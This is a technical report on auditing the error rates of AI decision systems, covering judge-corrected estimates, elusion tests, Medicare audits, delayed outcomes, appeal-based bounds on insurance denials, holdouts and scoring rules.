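*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts, under which a judge is worth using at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. The first judge in the example scores 0.62 and the second 0.32. Arawjo's software won't apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for an audit of rare errors, because at a 3% error rate, 15 cases would contain no errors about 63% of the time.

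Some researchers check that a judge agrees well with people and then analyse its uncorrected verdicts as if they were human ones. In simulations, Arawjo found that this often produced false differences between systems. For numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a convincing but false result, even though the procedure included several judges and two human raters.

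An auditor can get still more from the judge by treating flagged and unflagged cases as separate strata. In the first example, about 69% of the flagged cases contain real errors, compared with 0.26% of the unflagged ones. Reviewing 137 flagged and 363 unflagged cases would cut the standard error to about 0.30 points. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the experts would expect to find only one miss among the 363 unflagged cases, and finding a second would raise the estimate by 0.26 points. They must still review unflagged cases to find errors the judge missed.

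The auditor should use the same version of the judge throughout. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) shows that the same answers can get a different score when the judge changes. Newer judges were not reliably better. Asking one judge several times and taking a vote added little, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. If the vendor withdraws the old version partway through the audit, the new one should mark all the cases again, including those the experts have reviewed.

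### Sampling the discarded documents

Law firms have long used a sampling method that is also useful for other audits. In a large lawsuit, software or search terms divide a company's documents into those worth reading and a discard pile. The other side never sees the discard pile, so the firm draws a random sample from it and has lawyers look for relevant documents. This is called an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of the discard pile that is relevant.

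A low elusion rate can hide many missed documents. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent dispute, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 emails from a discard pile of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Parties sometimes accept rates as high as 2%. But the pile later grew to 662,502 emails, and Philip Favro, a lawyer the court had appointed to settle disputes in the case, calculated that about 530 of them would be relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant emails, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. After redoing four of its searches, Deal Genius had handed over only 54 documents.

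O2COOL then requested a search for two people's names together with words about neck fans. The search found 28 more emails, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro thought this cast doubt on the test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search. He was right to order more searching, but the absence of those 28 emails from the sample is weak evidence against the test. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, and the test had already implied that hundreds of relevant emails remained.

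Favro's other criticism is stronger. Deal Genius had exported two employees' entire mailboxes, although the search covered only about four years, so the pile may have contained hundreds of thousands of emails that nobody had asked for. Adding irrelevant documents to a pile lowers its elusion rate without finding any more relevant ones. An insurer could lower its measured error rate in the same way by filling the log with renewals too simple for any model to get wrong.

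A more useful measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Lawyers often estimate it from an elusion test alone, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes an example from the Redgrave test, where contract lawyers used ranking software to review 45,004 documents. A sample of the documents that the software had set aside contained nothing relevant, so the software reported a recall of 100%. But when an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, recall was 64%. The lawyers had read many of the missing documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant, so those documents were not in the pile that the software sampled.

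Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, gives a worked example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. A firm has five million documents. Its lawyers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and never read the other four million. An expert then checks a sample from each pile:

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
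| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test of the unread pile treats all the lawyers' decisions as correct, so it gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. The example is extreme, since the lawyers wrongly rejected 40% of the documents they marked irrelevant. But Forrest also cites real comparisons from a 2024 study. In one, the elusion method gave a recall of 94% and the fuller method gave 65%. In another, the figures were 91% and 55%.

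The three sample sizes come from a 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig.*, a lawsuit over chicken prices. The court required the parties to mix the 3,000 documents and have an expert review them without knowing which sample each came from. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the content of the missed documents also matters, since one email that proves a conspiracy can be more important than a thousand duplicates.

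Other courts have since required the same method. In April 2025, a New Jersey judge in a case about insulin prices rejected an elusion-only plan from Express Scripts, a company that manages drug benefits (eDiscovery Today, *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court*, 2025). According to ACEDS, the judge feared that the plan's recall figures would be "opaque and potentially unreliable".

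But an outsider has no general right to these figures. In July 2026 a California court refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates and error rates for an AI review of 204,444 documents. The other side first had to point to a specific deficiency (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). That is hard without the figures, so anyone who wants them should get the sampling method into the written agreement before the review starts.

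Other clients also have cases that their AI didn't flag. At a hospital, these are the patients for whom the sepsis model issued no alert, so the auditor should sample them as well as the alerts.

### Medicare's annual payment audit

The US government already runs a large audit of this kind on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Medicare pays many doctors and hospitals directly. Each year CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, draws a stratified random sample of their claims, requests the medical records, and has reviewers check whether the claims followed the rules. Providers have 45 days to send the records. The sample includes denied claims as well as paid ones, according to the 2026 revision of CMS's manual, so the audit can also find wrongful denials.

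For the 2025 fiscal year, CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts improper payments at 6.55% of spending, or $28.83 billion. The rate was 3.15% for most hospital inpatient care but 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. Equipment accounted for about 2% of the spending and 8% of the improper payments, so equipment claims are worth sampling separately.

Estimating separate error rates for subgroups takes many more reviews than estimating one overall rate. CMS explains that until 2002, government inspectors used about 6,000 claims a year, enough for a national rate but too few for separate rates by type of service or provider. The sample later grew to 50,000. CMS announced that it would fall to 37,500 from the 2025 reporting year, as quoted by AAPC, an organisation for medical billing staff. A hospital that wants an error rate for every department faces the same problem on a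 smaller scale.

The Medicare audit counts a payment as improper if the records are insufficient to judge it. This stops providers from improving their results by losing paperwork, but it makes the improper payment rate hard to interpret. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* quotes CMS as warning that the rate "is not a measure of fraud", because some payments are counted only for a missing document. An AI audit should report missing records separately from proven errors.

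### Checking the results early

Expert reviews are expensive, so an auditor will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But a 95% confidence interval is reliable only if the auditor chose the sample size in advance. Suppose a contract promises an error rate of 3%, and the true rate is exactly 3%. An auditor who checks once, at the end, has about a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is different. If the auditor checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first apparent difference, the chance rises to about 19%.

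Law firms sometimes make a similar mistake with elusion tests. If the sample contains relevant documents, the firm uses them to retrain its software, continues the review and tests again until it passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that such a review tends to stop on a lucky sample. Suppose 1% of the discard pile is relevant and the firm passes if a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant. The firm has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, even if the retraining achieves nothing.

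A confidence sequence lets the auditor check the results as often as necessary and stop at any point. It gives a new interval after every reviewed case, and with 95% probability all the intervals contain the true rate. The mathematician Herbert Robbins and colleagues introduced the idea decades ago, and *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies it to financial audits.

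Lin and colleagues build theirs from imaginary bets. In a test of whether the error rate could be 3%, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate is higher. Each correct case multiplies the gambler's money by 0.85, and each error multiplies it by 5.85. If the true rate is 3%, the game is fair, because 0.97 × 0.85 + 0.03 × 5.85 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40. If the gambler reaches $40, the auditor can therefore reject 3% as too low. With a true rate of 10%, this would typically take about 120 cases.

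A second gambler bets that the rate is lower than 3%, and the auditor repeats the exercise for every other possible rate. The interval contains every rate for which neither gambler has yet reached $40. The chance that the interval ever excludes the true rate is at most 2 in 40, or 5%.

Being able to stop early usually requires extra reviews. On 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, Lin and colleagues compared how many reviews different methods needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 points at 95.5% confidence. An older confidence sequence, which allows early stopping, typically needed 4,021 reviews, compared with 1,481 for the ordinary formula with a fixed sample size. Their own confidence sequence needed 603, because it also concentrated the reviews on the labels and camera locations where errors were hardest to predict. On two of their other three datasets, the ordinary formula needed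 fewer reviews than their method. However, that formula relies on an approximation, and the researchers gave it the true variance, which an auditor would not know.

The same process can include an AI judge. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one confidence sequence for the judge's average and another for the expert-minus-judge difference, then adds the two. If the contract fixes the sample size and nobody looks at the results early, an ordinary interval is simpler and usually narrower. An auditor who may ask for more cases if the first batch raises doubts should use a confidence sequence from the start.

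### Keeping the choice away from the client

Weighting can correct for an uneven sample only if the auditor knows each case's chance of selection. That chance may depend on things the auditor can see, such as the size of a policy or an AI judge's score. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* explains that the chance must not also depend on the right answer, which the auditor doesn't yet know. A client that already knows which claims went badly breaks this condition if it chooses the sample.

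Suppose 1,500 of the insurer's 50,000 decisions are wrong, a rate of 3%, and the insurer removes 1,000 of the wrong ones before the auditor draws a sample. About 1% of the remaining decisions are wrong. Reviewing more cases would make everyone more certain of this false figure. With 5,000 reviews, the confidence interval would be about 0.7% to 1.3%. The insurer may also bias the sample unintentionally if it sends the files that are easiest to find and leaves out disputed claims that are still on a lawyer's desk.

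The auditor should not choose the sample freely either, since one who wants a dramatic result could pick suspicious-looking cases. A public random number solves both problems. The client first seals the log and tells the auditor how many entries it contains. They agree on a program that turns a number into a list of entries, then run it on a number that neither can predict or control, such as the next national lottery result. Either side can run the program again to confirm the list. The draw should happen after the model has made its decisions, because employees who knew which cases the experts would review could handle those cases more carefully.

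The client may still fail to produce some of the files. If the auditor replaced them with other cases, the client could hide embarrassing decisions by withholding their files. The auditor should instead keep the missing cases in the total and calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. If the auditor draws 500 cases, the client produces 480, and the experts find 15 errors, the error rate in the sample is 3% if all the missing decisions were right and 7% if they were all wrong. The 20 missing files create more uncertainty than the random sampling does.

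## Scoring decisions whose outcomes arrive late or never

An insurer can hand over every file and still lack many of the outcomes. A warehouse it accepted last month may burn down next year, so nobody knows that outcome yet. The insurer will never receive a claim for a warehouse it declined. If a third owner repaired the sprinklers because of the model's warning, the fire the model predicted may never happen. Experts can judge the reasoning in all three files today, but checking the predictions requires outcomes, and only the first warehouse will ever have a usable one.

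The simplest score uses only the cases that already have labels. Whether it misleads depends on how the labels arrived. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, distinguish four patterns:

| How labels arrive | Example | A score from labelled cases only |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed delay | The insurer judges every policy eighteen months after it starts | Right, but eighteen months old |
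| After a random delay | Laboratory results come back in days or weeks | Right but out of date, if wrong decisions take as long to label as correct ones |
| Only after certain decisions | A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to | Biased |
| For a random sample | Experts review 5% of cases, whatever the model decided | Unbiased, but less precise |

These patterns often occur together. In Prati and de Faria's credit example, the lender eventually sees the outcome of every loan it approves and of a few randomly chosen ones it would otherwise have rejected. The patterns only describe whether and when a label appears, so they don't cover outcomes that the decision changed.

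### Errors that have not surfaced yet

Suppose an insurer's model accepts 1,000 policies in September, and an error surfaces when a claim investigation finds that the model overlooked a risk in the file. Eventually 30 errors will surface, a rate of 3%, but only 6 have by the end of December. If the auditor treats every other policy as correct, the calculated error rate is 0.6%. If the auditor counts only the policies with a verdict, the calculated rate is 100%, because nobody investigates a policy without a claim.

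The auditor should group decisions by the month the model made them and compare groups only at the same age. Mixing the months would make a fast-growing insurer look good, because more of its decisions would be too recent for errors to have surfaced.

Insurers have long used a method called the chain ladder to predict how much they will still have to pay on recent policies, and it works for errors too. The table shows how many errors had surfaced at each age in four groups of 1,000 decisions:

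| Month of decision | By 3 months | By 6 months | By 12 months | By 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 8 | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| December 2025 | 6 | 15 | 24 | |
| June 2026 | 6 | 15 | | |
| September 2026 | 6 | | | |

A development factor measures how much the count grows from one age to the next, using every group old enough to have reached both:

factor from 3 to 6 months = (20 + 15 + 15) / (8 + 6 + 6) = 2.5

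factor from 6 to 12 months = (32 + 24) / (20 + 15) = 1.6

factor from 12 to 18 months = 40 / 32 = 1.25

Multiplying the September count by all three gives its expected final count:

6 × 2.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 30

The three factors multiply to 5, which means that 20% of errors surface within three months. This assumes that none surface after eighteen months.

The estimate of 30 is rough because it is based on only six errors. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, which for 6 is 2.4, or roughly 40%. The estimate is uncertain by the same 40%, and a 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 11 to 65. Even if no errors had surfaced, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 by this age and therefore 15 in the end. By six months, when about 15 errors should have surfaced, the uncertainty falls to about 26%. None of these figures includes the uncertainty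 in the factors, the last of which is based on a single group.

A decision also becomes less suspect the longer it goes without a problem. If 3% of decisions are errors and 20% of errors surface within three months, a policy that still looks fine at three months has a 2.4% chance of being an error:

(0.03 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.03 × 0.20) = 0.024

At twelve months, when 80% of errors have surfaced, the chance is about 0.6%.

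### When the delay pattern changes

The chain ladder assumes that errors in new decisions will surface as quickly as errors in old ones did. Suppose the insurer hires more investigators, so that 40% of errors surface within three months instead of 20%. The true number of errors is still 30, but 12 have now surfaced, and the old factors project a total of 60, so the model appears to make twice as many errors as it does.

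The opposite change is more dangerous. If the insurer cuts its investigation team and only 10% of errors surface in three months, the auditor will see 3 errors and predict 15 instead of the actual 30. A client that wanted a good result could lower the estimate this way without altering any record.

At three months, the auditor cannot tell from the count alone whether the model or the delay has changed. The six-month count helps because, if the larger team is the cause, errors will have grown by less than the usual factor of 2.5 since month three. The auditor should also ask the client about changes in staff, software and deadlines, and record both when each claim arrived and when somebody ruled on it. If claims arrive at the usual pace but rulings come sooner, the change is probably in the investigators rather than the model.

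A new model version can also change the delay. If it fixes the obvious errors, which surface first, but not the subtle ones, the old factors will make the new version look better than it is.

### Weighting each error by its chance of being visible

The chain ladder treats all the decisions in a group alike. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights can take account of differences between cases. A case is censored if observation stops before its outcome appears, either because the audit took place too soon or because the customer left. Each error that did surface stands in for similar errors that are still out of sight:

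estimated error rate = (1 / n) × sum of 1 / G(t) over all errors found so far

Here n is the number of decisions, t is how long an error took to surface, and G(t) is the share of decisions the auditor has been able to follow for at least that long.

If the model made 1,000 decisions in each of the last 20 months, the monthly groups are now between 1 and 20 months old. An error that took two months to surface could have appeared in 19 of the 20 groups, so its weight is 20/19, or about 1.05. An error that took 16 months could have appeared in only five groups, so its weight is 20/5, and it counts as four errors.

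If small firms cancel their policies more often than large ones, the auditor can calculate G(t) separately for each group. The method then assumes that, among small firms, those that cancel are no more likely to have an undiscovered error in their policy than those that stay. This assumption would fail if firms tended to cancel when they discovered a mistake in their policy. Weighting also can't account for errors that take longer to surface than the age of the oldest decision, because nobody has seen one yet.

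Advertisers have a similar problem, because a customer may buy something weeks after clicking on an advert. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) used about 16 million clicks recorded by the advertising company Criteo, with delays of up to 30 days. A model trained on outcomes visible within a short window scored about 0.02 AUC lower than one trained on the final outcomes. The gap disappeared as the window approached 30 days, and censoring weights narrowed it at shorter windows.

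A two-point loss in AUC is small, but AUC measures only how well cases are ranked. Delayed outcomes can leave that ranking nearly intact and still make an error count far too low. If only 20% of errors have surfaced, an auditor who counts them will underestimate the total by a factor of five.

Gaikwad's simulations also show that more data doesn't remove the bias. When labels of one class arrived faster than those of the other, models trained without the late cases or with them labelled negative levelled off at an error rate about 2.5 percentage points above that of the best possible model. Censoring weights brought the excess close to zero. A method that filled in missing labels with estimated probabilities did better still, but Gaikwad gave it the true delay pattern, which an auditor would have to estimate.

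Prati and de Faria also fill in missing labels with probabilities, which they take from the model under test and correct using the labels that have arrived. On real data, this recovered recall (the share of positive cases that the model caught) in some settings, but only partly corrected other measures. The method is risky for an audit because, if labels take longer to arrive than the period the score covers, the score is based entirely on the model's own probabilities.

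Labels can also come too early. In another of Gaikwad's simulations, labels were often wrong at first and became more reliable with time, but because the deadline was fixed, waiting longer left fewer cases to use. A moderate wait gave the best results. An adjuster's first estimate of a claim is an early label, so the contract should state which version of the verdict counts.

### Denials that nobody appeals

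An insurer that refuses to pay for a treatment may find out that it was wrong only if the patient appeals. Suppose patients appeal 10% of denials and the insurer overturns 82% of those. These overturned denials make up 8.2% of all denials, and nobody has checked the 90% that patients didn't appeal. The error rate is 8.2% if all of those were right and 98.2% if all of them were wrong:

lowest error rate = share appealed × share overturned

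highest error rate = lowest error rate + share not appealed

The 10% is a round number for illustration, but the 82% comes from an analysis of data from private Medicare Advantage plans by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. *KFF* (2025), the American Hospital Association's summary of the analysis, reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve care in advance in 2023, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the appealed refusals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has similar figures for 2024.

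In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published separate figures for patients leaving hospital. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover with care from nurses and therapists. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* covers long-term acute care hospitals, though the appeal rate below also includes rehabilitation hospitals.

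| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Possible error rate among all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10% | 82% | 8.2%–98.2% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6%–97.9% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3%–97.8% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17%–99% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals, June 2024 | About 33% | 36% | 12%–79% |

Each range is as wide as the share of denials that nobody appealed, so collecting more appeals at the same rate would not narrow it. The 2024 range covers almost 90 percentage points, even though insurers issued 4.1 million denials that year.

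Even these ranges assume that every appeal reached the right answer. KFF notes that an overturned denial may only mean that the first request lacked a document. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* adds that an insurer may give in to a weak appeal because upholding the denial sends the case to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. But the insurer decides the first appeal itself, so some denials it upholds may be wrong.

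Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the share of appealed denials that are overturned probably overstates the error rate for all denials. HHS's Office of Inspector General reviewed a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way if the sample behaves like a simple random one. In the same year, according to KFF, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. Using that figure as the error rate for all denials would have overstated the rate about sixfold.

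The comparison is imperfect because an appeal can include new documents, but missing paperwork was not always the patient's fault. In HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, reviewers found that some insurers had asked for more documents when the existing records were sufficient. Even a 13% error rate, if it still held in 2024, would mean more than 500,000 wrong denials that year.

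### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known accuracy figure for an insurance model comes from appeals. In November 2023, families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, over nH Predict, a model made by its subsidiary naviHealth. The model estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with six million others in a database. *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying for care, despite knowing that the model had a "90% error rate".

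The complaint in the UnitedHealth lawsuit states, "upon information and belief", that insurers or federal judges reversed over 90% of denials. Potter, a critic of the industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that this is the share of challenged denials. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but it takes that figure from a study of a different market, the plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act. If both figures held, the error rate among all denials could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%.

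An error rate for denials would also not measure the model's error rate, because it leaves out approved requests and includes any mistakes the insurer's staff added. UnitedHealth disputes that the model made the decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson describes nH Predict as "a guide" to the help a patient may need and says coverage is decided under Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

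The inspector general's 2026 figures give the families some support. According to AHA, naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. This suggests something was wrong with its reviews, but naviHealth may have had a different mix of patients, and the figures don't show how much nH Predict influenced its staff.

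Documents from inside the company could settle that. In March 2026, a federal magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of them (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and the court expects it to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

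### Finding out about the cases the model rejected

The most reliable way to estimate missing outcomes is to accept a random sample of the rejected cases. Suppose a model declines 2,000 applicants because it gives each of them more than a 20% chance of a claim within a year. The insurer picks 100 of them at random and accepts them anyway. If 9 make a claim within the year, the claim rate among declined applicants is about 9%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. That whole interval is below 20%, so the model is too strict. Each of the 100 represents 20 declined applicants, so about 180 of the 2,000 would have made a claim.

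This works only if employees treat the 100 like any other customers and cannot overrule the draw. If an underwriter recognises them and insists on new sprinklers, they will claim less than the applicants they represent. Applicants who have already bought cover elsewhere are also a problem, because those who would still accept may be riskier.

The insurer will lose money on some of these policies. It can limit its losses by excluding very large buildings, but then it learns nothing about the model's decisions on them. Even a 1% sample is far better than none because, as Prati and de Faria point out, nobody can check a correction for missing labels if no rejected case ever gets a label.

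For health insurance, having experts review a random sample of files is usually enough, because the file often shows whether the treatment met the rules. With only 250 files, the inspector general narrowed a range of about 90 points to about 8. Unlike random approval, this method depends on the reviewers' judgment and on complete files. It can show that a request met the rules, but not whether the treatment would have helped.

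If the client won't randomise, differences between its employees may partly substitute for randomisation. Suppose an insurer assigns applications to underwriters by rota, and each receives 1,000. A strict underwriter accepts 600, of which 30 lead to claims, and a lenient one accepts 900, of which 75 do. The lenient underwriter's 300 extra acceptances produce 45 extra claims, so the claim rate is about 15% among applicants whom only the lenient underwriter would accept, and whose outcomes are therefore missing from the strict underwriter's records.

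That calculation makes three assumptions:

- The rota gives both underwriters similar applicants. It fails if the difficult files go to the more experienced one.
- The underwriters affect claims only by accepting or declining, and not by setting different conditions.
- The lenient underwriter would accept everyone the strict one accepts.

The last assumption is doubtful. The underwriters Kahneman studied priced identical policies so differently that two of them would probably disagree about which applicants were risky, as well as about how much risk to take.

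An auditor can avoid that assumption by testing the model on the lenient underwriter's files. A 2017 study of bail decisions in New York City used this approach. The auditor removes the 300 applicants that the model rates as riskiest from the 900 accepted, then counts the claims among the other 600. If there are 20, the model did better than the strict underwriter, who had 30 claims from the same number of acceptances. The result still depends on the rota, and it doesn't cover the 100 applicants whom the lenient underwriter turned away.

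The figures for naviHealth and its competitors don't allow the same comparison. Although naviHealth was the strictest, nobody assigned patients to contractors by rota, so the difference between 14% and 9% could come from differences between their patients.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A correct warning can be scored as a false alarm if people act on it and prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without extra care. Doctors respond early and prevent 20 of those cases. The records then show 30 cases of sepsis and 70 apparent false alarms, so the model scores worse than if the doctors had ignored it, even though only 50 of the alarms were false.

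A prediction can also cause the outcome that appears to confirm it. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that managers set targets to keep nursing stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected. If an insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient goes home as a result, the records will show a stay of exactly the predicted length. The model could score almost perfectly on those records even if most patients needed another two weeks. New models may then learn from the same records. Stanford HAI warns that AI trained on an insurer's past decisions can treat the insurer's denials as evidence that the care was unnecessary.

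The auditor needs to know what would have happened without the prediction, and more records of the same kind will not show that. The auditor can find out with a holdout, a random group of cases in which the software logs the model's prediction but hides it from anyone who could act on it.

Before launch, a hospital can hold out every patient by running the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second sepsis model. After launch, it can hide a random share of alerts. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients and the software hides half of the alerts:

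| | Patients flagged | Developed sepsis | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert hidden | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Alert shown | 500 | 75 | 15% |

In the hidden group, 20% of the alerts were correct, which measures their accuracy. The difference between the groups measures how much the alerts help. They prevented sepsis in about 5% of flagged patients (95% interval 0.3% to 9.7%). Even an accurate model may have no benefit if doctors already know which patients are ill. If the treatment is cheap and safe, a fairly inaccurate model may still be useful. A client deciding whether to keep paying for the model therefore needs the randomised comparison.

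If the same doctors treat patients from both groups, an alert for one patient may make a doctor watch the others more closely, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The hospital can reduce this effect by randomising whole wards, but it will then need many more patients, because patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

Hiding alerts may also harm patients, so it is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help. The hospital should have an ethics committee approve the plan and agree in advance when to stop. If it cannot introduce the model everywhere at once, it can choose at random which wards start first and use the others as a holdout. Once the evidence shows a clear benefit, the hospital could restrict the holdout to patients just above the alert threshold, for whom the decision is borderline, but the results would then apply only to those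 patients.

Denied care needs a different design. Refusing treatment at random to test a model would be unethical, but an insurer can approve care at random. For nH Predict, the insurer would keep paying for some randomly chosen patients until their own doctors discharged them, then compare those stays with the model's estimates. The doctors might keep some patients longer than necessary, so this comparison would also need expert review.

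### Grading probabilities

Many models state a probability, such as a 90% chance of a claim within eighteen months. Marking this simply as right or wrong would throw away the difference between 60% and 90%. The Brier score keeps it by squaring the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

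logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

For both, the auditor averages over all cases, and lower is better.

| Stated chance of a claim | Brier, claim | Brier, no claim | Logarithmic, claim | Logarithmic, no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

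Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. If the true chance is q, the expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from chance, and the other term is smallest when p equals q. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 100% gives 0.30. Under a more obvious rule, the plain gap between p and y, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.42 and stating 100% gives 0.30, so the vendor would gain by making its model exaggerate its confidence.

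Brier scores tend to look good when events are rare. If 3% of policies lead to a claim, a model that always states 3% scores 0.0291 without reading any files. The auditor should report how much the audited model improves on that baseline. A score of 0.026 would be an improvement of about 11%.

The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score at exposing misplaced certainty about rare events. When a claim arrives, a model that gave it a 1% chance and one that gave it a 0.01% chance get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. However, a single wrong label can dominate the average logarithmic score, and a stated probability of zero can make it infinite. The parties should agree on a limit beforehand, for example by treating anything below 0.1% as 0.1%.

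Late outcomes distort these scores too. The auditor can score a policy as soon as it has a claim, but can't score one without a claim until it is eighteen months old. After three months, the only policies scored are therefore those with claims, and a model that gave every policy a 90% chance of a claim would earn an excellent 0.01. The auditor can either wait until the whole group is eighteen months old or use the censoring weights. In the example with twenty monthly groups, a claim that took two months again has a weight of 1.05. Only three groups are at least eighteen months old, so each policy that reached that age without a claim has a weight of 20/3, or 6.7. The client can also ask the model for separate probabilities of a claim within three, six and eighteen months, so that the auditor can score the shorter forecasts sooner.

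The auditor should score the probability recorded in the sealed log, because the client acted on that prediction. The vendor may offer to rerun the old cases through its current model, but that model may have learned from outcomes that arrived in the meantime, perhaps including those of the cases under test. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) reports the prediction made when a case arrived separately from a later, refined one.

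## Monitoring the model before outcomes arrive

An insurer with an eighteen-month blind period could use a failing model for a year before enough outcomes arrived to expose it. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study in which performance got worse over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, though it warns that this is not an estimate for medical tools. Until outcomes arrive, the auditor can watch proxy indicators, which are signals that may move with accuracy. Examples are the mix of cases, the model's stated confidence and how often employees overrule it. Whether an indicator works depends mainly on what has changed.

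### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time that makes a model's past results a poor guide to its present ones. In covariate drift, the cases change. Suppose an insurer tested its model mostly on furniture warehouses, and now a third of applicants store lithium batteries. In concept drift, the right answer changes for the same cases. Suppose Medicare starts covering a treatment in January that it didn't cover in December. A model that keeps recommending refusal is now wrong, even though the requests look the same as before.

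An outcome can also become more or less common, which changes some measures of accuracy even if the model works as well as before. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises no alert for 90% of other patients. If the share of patients with sepsis rises from 10% to 30%, the share of alerts that are correct rises from 47% to 77%. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor accuracy separately for cases with and without the outcome (the 80% and 90% here). In their tests, this method raised no extra false alarms about the model when only the frequency of the outcome changed, whereas detectors that tracked the overall error rate did.

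### Shifts in inputs and scores

The simplest indicator compares recent cases with those from an earlier period that already has labels. Financial firms commonly use the population stability index, which divides cases into bands and compares each band's share:

index = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a model used to rate 50% of applicants as low-risk, 30% as medium and 20% as high, and now rates 30% as low-risk, 30% as medium and 40% as high. The index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14, or 0.24. Many firms treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, but Solozobov criticises this threshold for having no theoretical basis.

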